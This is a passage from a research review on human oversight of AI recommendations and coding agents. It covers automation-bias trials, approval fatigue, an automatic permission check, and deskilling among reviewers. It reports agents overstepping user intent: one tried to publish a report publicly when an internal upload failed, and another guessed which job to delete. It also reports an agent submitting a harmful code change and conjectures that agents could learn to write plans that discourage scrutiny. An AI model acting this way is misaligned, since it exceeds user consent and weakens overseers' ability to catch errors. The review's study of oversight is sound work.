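In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected the opposite. Chance could account for this 12.5-point gap, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives the gap a standard error of about seven points. The pattern across all four blocks did show a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.037). The trial does not support the idea that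 recording a judgement beforehand is enough, though cognitive forcing has worked better in some other experiments.

One reason may be the study's design. Participants had only two possible answers, so an AI that was always wrong contradicted everyone who was right and agreed with everyone who was wrong. In the last block, a physician who correctly heard a murmur then saw the AI call the heart normal, while one who missed the murmur was reassured. Recording an answer first made the disagreement explicit, but it did not show participants which answer to believe.

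On five-point scales, participants' average confidence in their own classifications fell from 3.39 to 3.04 between the first and last blocks, and their average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Confidence dropped earlier than trust. In the judge-first group, participants became less confident even in their initial answers, although the accuracy of those answers had held steady. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question themselves instead of the system.

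When the researchers asked for comments afterwards, only six of the 48 said that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. The other 30 did not, although they had just worked through ten wrong recommendations in a row. That figure is probably the most worrying in the trial for a hospital that relies on its doctors to report malfunctions. The researchers point out that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions because they can compare results across many patients.

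Someone who believed the 96% figure would expect a 4% error rate. With *d′* = 2 and equal costs, the best threshold for that rate under the signal detection formula catches about 28% of errors. Participants caught 58% in the last block, so they had apparently become more suspicious than the advertised figure justified, but much less suspicious than they should have been. The comparison is rough because their *d′* is unknown, but it suggests that they were slow to update their estimate of how often the AI was wrong.

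### Whether over-trust is the main cause

Employers should teach people to trust AI less if over-trust causes these failures, but they should make checking easier if people accept wrong advice mainly because checking it takes too much effort. Romeo and Conti address this dispute in their review of 35 experimental studies, which appeared between 2015 and April 2025 and had 19,774 participants in total.

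There is plenty of evidence that trust matters. In a study of 223 dermatologists, it accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how much people relied on an AI's advice. But at least three-quarters of the variation had other causes, and some people rely on advice they say they distrust. In another study, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, yet followed it anyway. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, participants who considered the AI more reliable were no more influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat.

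The effort of checking is a strong rival explanation. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who checked its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Telling people that the system could make errors led them to check more, while stressing their responsibility for the outcome had no significant effect. People also spent less time checking when the dashboard combined everything into a single score, although their decisions were no worse. In other studies in the review, people relied more on wrong advice when the task was hard or their workload was high. People may therefore accept advice to save effort for something else, as with the busy pilots in the flight simulation, without firmly believing that the system is right.

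Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, on decisions about teachers' contracts in the Netherlands, participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The other two, on police officers and on mental-health diagnosis, found that people mostly accepted recommendations they already agreed with. These findings suggest that the main problem is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation bias does not explain why people follow wrong advice that they claim to dislike. They also note that mental-health practitioners tend to be unusually wary of AI.

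Both sides may be right about different reviewers. Someone with a firm opinion about a case, such as a pump operator who remembers the storm, can use the AI's agreement as support, while someone without one, such as an office reviewer who has never seen the plant, may adopt the AI's. The three studies give some reason to hope that operators with strong knowledge of a case will resist bad advice, but they also imply that operators with strong and mistaken beliefs will welcome bad advice that confirms them.

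Romeo and Conti sound more optimistic about expertise than Parasuraman and Manzey, because they consider professional experience the most important protection. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* also discusses. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

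In an experiment with 9,000 people who had to identify aircraft, those who knew least about AI tended to avoid its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to the right balance. A short course might therefore make some employees trust AI too much. The doctors in Pakistan could conceivably be an example, though no one has tested that.

Romeo and Conti's review uses "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, so it provides little evidence about whether people failed to look or looked and still deferred to the system. It also includes only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so it may leave out experiments in which people handled bad advice well and the researchers didn't use those terms.

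### An hour in the laboratory and years on the job

Complacency set in after about 20 minutes in the flight simulation, but an experiment that short cannot show what happens after two years. Attention might keep falling as correct outputs accumulate. Reviewers might also learn where their system tends to fail and concentrate their checks there. A person with 40 recordings and no feedback can hardly learn this. Schlicker and colleagues add that long reliance on an accurate system may weaken people's own diagnostic skill, and that fatigue and time pressure make oversight harder than in their quiet room.

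The error rates in these trials are also unrealistically high. Few hospitals would keep a system that gave wrong advice about half its patients, or 12 mammograms in 40. Errors at work are usually rarer, and research on rare targets suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of them. But a working doctor has more reason to care about each error than a volunteer with an imaginary patient. Rarer errors would tend to raise the miss rate and greater motivation would tend to lower it, so the miss rate from any of these trials is a poor estimate of the rate on a ward.

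To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters also withheld most of what an operator would know. The heart-sound participants knew each patient's age group and sex and the recording's location on the chest. They could not see whether the patient was short of breath on the stairs, or remember that the same faint murmur had worried a colleague five years earlier but turned out to be harmless. A family doctor might have good reason to overrule the AI based on such a memory, but might also have 30 more AI reports to sign before going home.

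## What reviewers of AI drafts and AI agents do in practice

In most experiments so far, people received one recommendation at a time, on a case that fitted on a single screen. An AI agent gives its reviewer much more to read. If the water plant replaced its scheduling system with an agent, the agent might first propose a plan for the overhaul, then ask permission for individual steps, such as ordering a seal or changing the rota. As it worked, it would keep a trace, which is a record of its actions and its stated reasons for them, and at the end it would deliver the finished schedule. The reviewer could catch the mistake about the backup pump at any of these points, but might still miss it every time.

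Agents also often work faster than anyone can read. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that some users let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work alone for more than 40 minutes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. Four sessions running for 40 minutes would produce 160 minutes of agent work.

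Digital Watch reports that experienced users approve fewer steps individually but interrupt more often when something seems unusual. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and it probably works well when an agent starts deleting the wrong folder. It would work less well for the overhaul plan, which looks entirely normal.

### How developers oversee software agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews by three Microsoft researchers with 17 developers about how they oversee software agents. All 17 used agents at least weekly in their professional work, 12 of them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more.

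The developers oversaw the agent in at least four ways. They configured it before giving it a task, which can include writing a file of standing instructions. They then planned the work with it, monitored it while it ran, and reviewed what it produced. Earlier research had concentrated on monitoring and review, when the agent is already making mistakes or has made them.

Unwritten knowledge is easier to contribute during planning than when reviewing finished work. Suppose a developer knows that another team still relies on an old, undocumented function. During planning, she can mention this in one sentence. If she waits for the finished change, she has to notice that the function is missing among several hundred altered lines.

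The developers found agents' code difficult to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is partly reasonable, because a computer can run thousands of tests in the time a person takes to read a page. But code can pass its tests and still be unfit for use, as Rein's programming tasks showed. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

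An agent that runs into an obstacle may depart from its approved plan, so reviewers who read only the plan because it is much shorter than the trace can miss what the agent did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped it. A person who had approved a plan to share the report internally would have had no reason to expect the agent to try to publish it.

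Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Interviews cannot measure how many errors the developers' shortcuts let through, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, although on separate teams. Few reviewers are better placed than these developers, who had done the underlying work for years, could run the code themselves, and knew their projects. The researchers expect people with less experience to find oversight harder.

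### Errors in plain view

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise an agent and counted the errors they missed. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Participants in the first study worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with agents, but not with this one.

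Participants ran three tasks at the same time. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Even so, of the 31 attempts that finished in time and without technical faults, 16 produced a wrong result. The result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe list and ten of 12 at the aquarium calculation.

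In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added, but the cart in the browser held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible on screen.

Detecting these errors required no inside knowledge. The participants had not done the searches themselves, but they had the live browser and the agent's screenshots as independent evidence. The problem was that they had too much to look at. Nine of the 12 complained that the plans, screenshots and explanations were long-winded, repetitive or hard to follow, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

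The researchers then tested three shorter displays on people who had to judge whether a finished answer was right. Participants found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's specification, fewer with a display based on citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably, and displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. The same explanation would justify approving the overhaul plan, since the AI's method was reasonable and only its information about the pump was wrong.

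For the third study, the researchers built a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. An employer who judged the display by its users' speed and confidence would think it a success.

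Listing assumptions should in principle help with missing context, because a reviewer who reads "backup pump available" has a specific claim to dispute. But the list can contain only the assumptions the system identifies. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also want displays to cover information the agent looked for and did not find, sources it never opened, and choices that mattered but seemed too minor to interrupt the user about. The choices of measure and method that an agent made for most of Anthropic's 50 analysts could easily fall into that last group.

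Participants also changed their minds about what counted as correct. Some altered the task after seeing the agent's first final answer, and one noticed an error in the recipe list but considered it acceptable. The researchers had to adjust their marking to fit each person's revised wishes.

When reviewers revise their standard as they review, checking is harder to measure, but the revision may also be one way tacit context enters the work. People often discover a requirement only when they see a result that breaks it. A manager at the water plant might see a date on the overhaul plan and remember that the town's summer fair is that week. Only someone who knows the town can make that revision, so a reviewer who has just the original request will keep applying the old standard.

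### Permission requests and approval fatigue

Coding agents can delete files, publish data and change live systems, so Claude Code originally asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026, the company put the acceptance rate at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

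Approving 97% of commands does not prove that users are careless, because users who rejected exactly the right commands would do the same if 3% deserved rejection. Anthropic thinks many users approve commands by reflex, and cites as evidence that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Part of that difference must arise because most individual commands are routine, whereas a user may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach. But a plan is also short, describes the whole task and comes before any work has been done, so it gives people a better chance to use what they know.

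To measure reviewers' attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which another AI model decides whether each action may go ahead.

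Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases in which only the person or only the automatic check blocked the command. The remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the automatic check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers blocked about 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

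Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. If the chance that the reviewer pays attention in the overhaul example were 0.136 instead of 0.8, the chance of catching the error would fall from 22% to less than 4%. Reviewers may well read a maintenance plan more closely than the fiftieth request in a session, but a plant that split its plan into 50 small approvals could not count on that.

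The testers were professionals, but they were working in an environment built for the study and would probably have been more careful with their own files. The danger was plain from the command itself, so they needed no other information to recognise it. The experiment therefore shows how badly people can do at noticing a visible problem, but it provides little evidence about how often they recognise a harmful command that looks harmless.

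Anthropic's incident log describes a harmful command that might look harmless. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. The user can recognise the right job at a glance, but an automatic check can only detect that the agent guessed. Anthropic designed its check to block such guesses, and the agent can then ask the user which job to cancel.

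For the same reason, the check sometimes misjudges whether a user has consented. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant. Anthropic acknowledged that replacing careful approval of every action with the automatic check would arguably be a step backwards.

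In August 2026 Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the check was at least as safe as the way people typically handle permission requests, and announced that it would make auto mode the default on most of its plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and part of its evidence is weak. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence, because the people and the check judged the same commands.

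### An AI employee on the organisation chart

Some firms now give an AI agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. In *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues warn against this, citing a study of more than 1,200 managers. They report that managers found 18% fewer errors when the study presented the AI as an employee.

The working paper behind the study, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), reports a more complicated result. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, of whom 813 completed the experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned managers to be told that the drafts came from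 an AI tool they had used, an AI employee they supervised named ALEX-3, or a human employee they supervised named Alex.

Across all 813 managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The decline appeared only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart. They were 23% of the people surveyed, which would be about 190 of the 813, or some 60 per label, if the same share completed the experiment. Each review's score combined the share of errors the manager caught with the share of flagged items that were errors. In this subgroup, the average score was 0.44 with the "AI tool" label and about 0.07 lower with the "AI employee" label, a drop of 16%. The 18% in the published summary may refer only to the share of errors caught.

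Managers in the subgroup also assigned themselves about nine percentage points less of the responsibility for the documents, and the AI about eight points more. In an interview, one manager said of an AI's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." A firm cannot penalize an AI, so if it lets its managers think this way, it may have nobody who feels obliged to check the AI's work.

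These managers also requested another review more often, with the rate rising 22 points from 50%. Wiles and colleagues worry that people will pass work along instead of checking it. But the experiment paid managers for requesting another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught most. Some of the extra requests may therefore have come from managers who correctly judged that they had done a poor job.

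The descriptions differed in more than the word "employee". Managers had only "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, which might suggest that it had proved itself. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers in the subgroup did not review his drafts any worse. The researchers also found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not account for the pattern. Still, the result comes from one subgroup in a preliminary paper and needs another trial before firms rewrite their charts because of it.

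All the managers reviewed such documents at least quarterly in their own jobs, yet even those who believed a tool had written the drafts averaged only 0.48 on the combined score. The company in the exercise was fictional, so a finance manager could notice a wrong total but could not know, for example, that a department had closed in March.

### Reviewers who can look at the scan

People sometimes stop serious errors by AI systems. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent submitted a harmful change to a real software project, and the project's human maintainer stopped it.

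A recent trial offers more systematic evidence from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart. A sonographer usually performs the scan and drafts a report, which a cardiologist then checks and finalises. Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care group, writes in *The KP AI ECHO INSIGHT Study* that the trial aims to save both professions time without losing accuracy. According to its registration, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the trial used past patients' scans and randomly assigned each to an AI, a sonographer or a cardiologist for a first draft. A different cardiologist, who did not know where the draft came from, produced the final report. Buzby (2026) reports in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* that the reviewing cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones.

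*AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI drafts and 49.7% of the human drafts, so they were not approving reports automatically. They could not identify the AI's drafts, so knowing the source could not affect their trust in a draft. At a hospital that used AI for every draft, cardiologists would know the source and could get used to it.

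The cardiologists had two advantages over most of the reviewers in this section. They still did the underlying work, since reading heart scans was their profession. They could also examine the images, so they did not have to judge a report by whether it sounded plausible. Allegheny County's hotline workers similarly had the caller's account as well as the risk score.

But a change is not necessarily a correction. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who did not take part in the trial, told Medical News Today that experienced readers often disagree, and that a one-grade difference in any of 15 measurements counted as substantial. If the measurements were independent, a 4.5% chance of a change in each would alter about half of all reports (1 − 0.955¹⁵ ≈ 0.5). In a 2023 trial of AI estimates of one measurement, the heart's pumping function, cardiologists substantially changed only 16.8% of the AI's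 assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers', according to *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*.

Tadwalkar mainly objects that the newer trial had no independent measure of accuracy. The cardiologists saw each draft before deciding whether to change it, so the draft may have influenced them to leave some errors alone. They may also have replaced some correct measurements with wrong ones. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested AI advice on a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. None of the five cardiologists consistently accepted the AI's recommendations, but generally, the more they accepted, the more their accuracy improved. The average improvement was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.064). Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who often disagrees with an AI may be making its work worse.

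The AI's performance also varied by measurement, which the overall figure does not show. Tadwalkar said that the AI performed about as well as the sonographers but not as well as the cardiologists. It was better at assessing pumping function than at assessing aortic stenosis or estimating pressures on the right side of the heart. A reviewer who misses an underestimated stenosis could delay a patient's valve replacement, so the stenosis measurement may matter more than several others combined.

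Cardiologists spent an average of 4.6 minutes finalising an AI draft, compared with 8.5 minutes on a report without AI. But Tadwalkar pointed out that many cardiologists already start from a sonographer's draft, which took 282 seconds to review, against 274 for the AI's. Saving eight seconds is disappointing for a hospital that hoped to clear its backlog, but the similar times are reassuring because they suggest the cardiologists did not rush through the AI's reports.

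Since the trial used stored scans, the sonographers who drafted reports for it had probably not met the patients. In ordinary practice, the sonographer has just scanned the patient and may know that one view is blurred because he was in too much pain to lie on his left side. If an AI drafts the report, the cardiologist will learn this only if the sonographer writes it down or tells the cardiologist.

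## How reviewing instead of doing wears away the reviewer's knowledge

The cardiologists who corrected AI-drafted readings of heart scans still read scans for a living, and the first reviewers at the water plant would probably be the old pump crew. Both groups learned the work by doing it. If they only review for the next ten years, their skill may fade and their knowledge of the particular site or patient may go out of date. Their replacements may never have done the work.

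### Three kinds of loss

Practised skill includes spotting a faint shadow on a scan or hearing that a pump is labouring. *Ontological deskilling* describes how clinicians who delegate a task lose chances to repeat it, be corrected and consolidate what they learn. A reviewer may see more cases than ever, but no longer has to produce an answer and find out whether it worked. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when she would lose her feel for a strategic omission. The article has no data on this. Such skill probably fades over months or years, and practice can probably restore much of it.

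A reviewer's knowledge of a particular site can go out of date even if the reviewer forgets nothing. A technician who moved from the pump house to the review office in May may remember the pumps perfectly and still know nothing about a storm in June. The knowledge goes out of date as fast as the site changes, and practice on a simulator would not update it.

Newcomers who rely on AI may never learn the skill at all. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls it "never-skilling" when trainees fail to build sound mental models because AI spares them the struggle of reaching a diagnosis. An organisation may not notice the problem for years, because its experienced staff leave only gradually. This may also be the hardest loss of knowledge to reverse, since by the time the organisation notices, there may be nobody left to teach the work.

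### Why the figures can still look healthy

Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators. A small calculation shows how an organisation could do this without noticing. Suppose the water plant's first reviewers all come from the pump crew and know every relevant unwritten fact. Each year 15% of them leave, newcomers who have never worked at the plant take their places, and a fifth of the original facts go out of date. Nobody in the review office learns new ones. As before, a reviewer who knows a fact has a 0.5 chance of thinking of it, a 0.8 chance of paying attention and a 0.9 chance of being able to act. Of every 100 errors, 90 are visible in the output, and reviewers catch 95% of those.

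| Years after the change | Original crew still reviewing | Their facts still current | Missing-context errors caught | All errors caught, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 36% | 89 |
| 1 | 85% | 80% | 24% | 88 |
| 3 | 61% | 51% | 11% | 87 |
| 5 | 44% | 33% | 5% | 86 |

The overall figure falls by only three errors in a hundred, which a manager could easily attribute to chance. Over the same five years, reviewers come to miss nearly all the errors that require knowledge of the plant to catch. The rates are invented, and the decline would probably be slower in practice because real reviewers would hear some news about the plant over lunch. But an organisation that tracks only the last column is unlikely to notice it.

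### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres used the system on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system's introduction, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the change.

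Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they worked with AI, their rate was 25.3%, still lower than before they began using it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

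The study's result has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they split age only into under 60 and 60 or over, which is crude when age matters so much.

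The doctors were also busier, with total procedures at the centres rising from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that tiredness or haste could account for the fall. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist, points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record withdrawal time, the time doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they pull the camera back, so nobody can tell whether they hurried.

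Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, so some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of the missing detections, and their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance.

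Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking the screen. Doctors who had got used to waiting for a marker might have kept waiting on days without AI. A hospital might correct that kind of complacency much faster than a real loss of skill.

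### What later studies found

*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling in clinical practice and found only the Polish study. Most other colonoscopy research has not found the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill.

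Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. But the Norwegian measure excluded growths under 5 mm, and three of the seven less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

A Japanese study is a closer comparison because its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. Over three years, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched patients at a hospital that had installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described this result as reassuring but noted that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and was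 co-written by developers of the AI system. Doctors may also improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

Together, these studies suggest that a lasting loss of skill is unlikely among experienced endoscopists, at least over a few months or years. In a letter replying to critics, the Polish researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating". But the research is weak evidence about people who only review. The doctors were more like operators with an assistant than reviewers with a draft, because they all still steered the camera and looked at the whole bowel.

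The most encouraging result on newcomers comes from Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025). *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unassisted procedures each, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on the inspection, and the researchers think they had learned from the frequent alerts to look carefully. The study had 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one or two naturally meticulous people could explain the gap. All six also had to perform at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, so those who trained with AI still did the work themselves.

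Beginners may also rely on AI more. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers relied on it most, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using it. If the same is true elsewhere, beginners are both the least able to recognise a wrong alert and the most likely to follow it.

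### Anthropic's engineers on their own skills

Software engineers have moved further from doing to reviewing. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them, from August 2025. On average, they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work. One estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70% of the job.

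Some worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision": people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but may lose those skills by using it. One said that losing the ability to use AI safely was a greater danger than losing the ability to code alone. Another described a loss closer to tacit context. An engineer who tracks down a difficult fault by hand reads many documents and much code that turn out to be irrelevant, and gradually learns how the whole system works. The pump technician who walks past the backup on the way to the store learns about the plant in much the same way. Claude goes straight to the fault, so the engineer never does that extra reading.

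Engineers also learned less from each other. One sent Claude 80–90% of the questions that might once have gone to colleagues. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. Claude may well explain a programming language better than a busy colleague, but a colleague might mention that the team tried the same fix last year and had to undo it. Claude would know that only if someone had written it down. About half of those interviewed said their collaboration had not changed.

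The study asked people for their opinions and did not test their skills, so their worries, though plausible and specific, can't show how much skill anyone had lost. Respondents were not anonymous, they worked for the company whose product they were assessing, and the interviewers took the first 53 who replied. Their answers also concern models that Anthropic has since replaced.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

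Mitchell and colleagues make the broadest version of this argument in their August 2026 position paper on AI agents, which contains no new experiments. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because an agent takes over the searching, comparing and doubting that used to exercise a person's judgement. The person then knows less about the task, relies on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent explanation, and loses track of what the agent is doing. This makes the person less able to step in when something goes wrong.

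The paper then describes a possible feedback loop. Developers train many AI systems on people's reactions, and may treat an approval as a sign of good work. If tired reviewers approve plans because they read smoothly, and enough of those approvals go into training, the system may learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends it. Such plans would make later reviewers even less careful.

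At the water plant, training the AI on reviewers' approvals could lead it to leave the line about the backup pump out of its plan, and that line might have reminded a reviewer of the storm.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| People who hand work to AI practise it less | Anthropic's staff report this |
| Their skill then declines | Disputed: the colonoscopy studies disagree, and none tested people who only review |
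| People approve more carelessly after many requests | Measured: Anthropic's paid coding testers blocked far fewer dangerous commands late in a session |
| Approvals influence how developers train and judge agents | Plausible: training on human feedback is common, but the weight of careless approvals is unknown |
| Agents learn to produce output that discourages scrutiny | Conjecture: the nearest evidence is that users prefer chatbots that agree with them |
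| This output makes reviewers worse over time | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues reasonably call the loop "potential". They also mention that developers increasingly use feedback from AI models instead of people, and see this as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct a system. But this shift would also weaken the loop, because careless human approvals would have less influence on training. Developers could weaken it further by checking a sample of approved work before training on it.

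The claim that reviewing wears away the reviewer's knowledge is slightly overstated. Most of the evidence for it concerns people who use AI for a task, and they probably lose any skill they do lose because they have stopped doing the task. Reviewing could even teach something. A junior engineer who reads a hundred good solutions and has to explain each one might learn more than a colleague who writes ten mediocre ones, though probably not if she approves each one in a few seconds.

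### Adaptation, obsolete skills and a wider view

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that an agent is harder to supervise because it acts and asks for permission, whereas a search engine returns a page for someone to read. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Both points have some force, but the Norwegian trial suggests that an early dip may not last.

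Some of Anthropic's engineers thought they no longer needed the skills they were losing. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and few now regret that programming languages do it for them. One engineer doubted that coding would ever go back to the way it was, and so saw no point in worrying about getting rusty. This is a good argument for letting go of skills that nobody uses any more, even for checking. Programmers don't inspect how their language handles memory every time they run a program. But if an employer still expects a person to catch an AI's coding mistakes, that person still needs to be able to recognise them. An employer who thinks the skill is obsolete should consider dropping the review as well.

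Reviewers may also use their time better. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who leaves some of the search for growths to AI might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Some of Anthropic's staff similarly said they now thought more about the product and its users than about the code.

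Someone who reviews maintenance plans for ten water plants might notice that the same model of pump fails after every storm, a pattern no single crew could see. But she would be less likely than a crew member to know that the backup at one of those plants cut out last Tuesday. Her employer would gain knowledge of patterns across plants but lose knowledge of recent events at each plant, which the AI also lacks.

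### What a long-term study would have to measure

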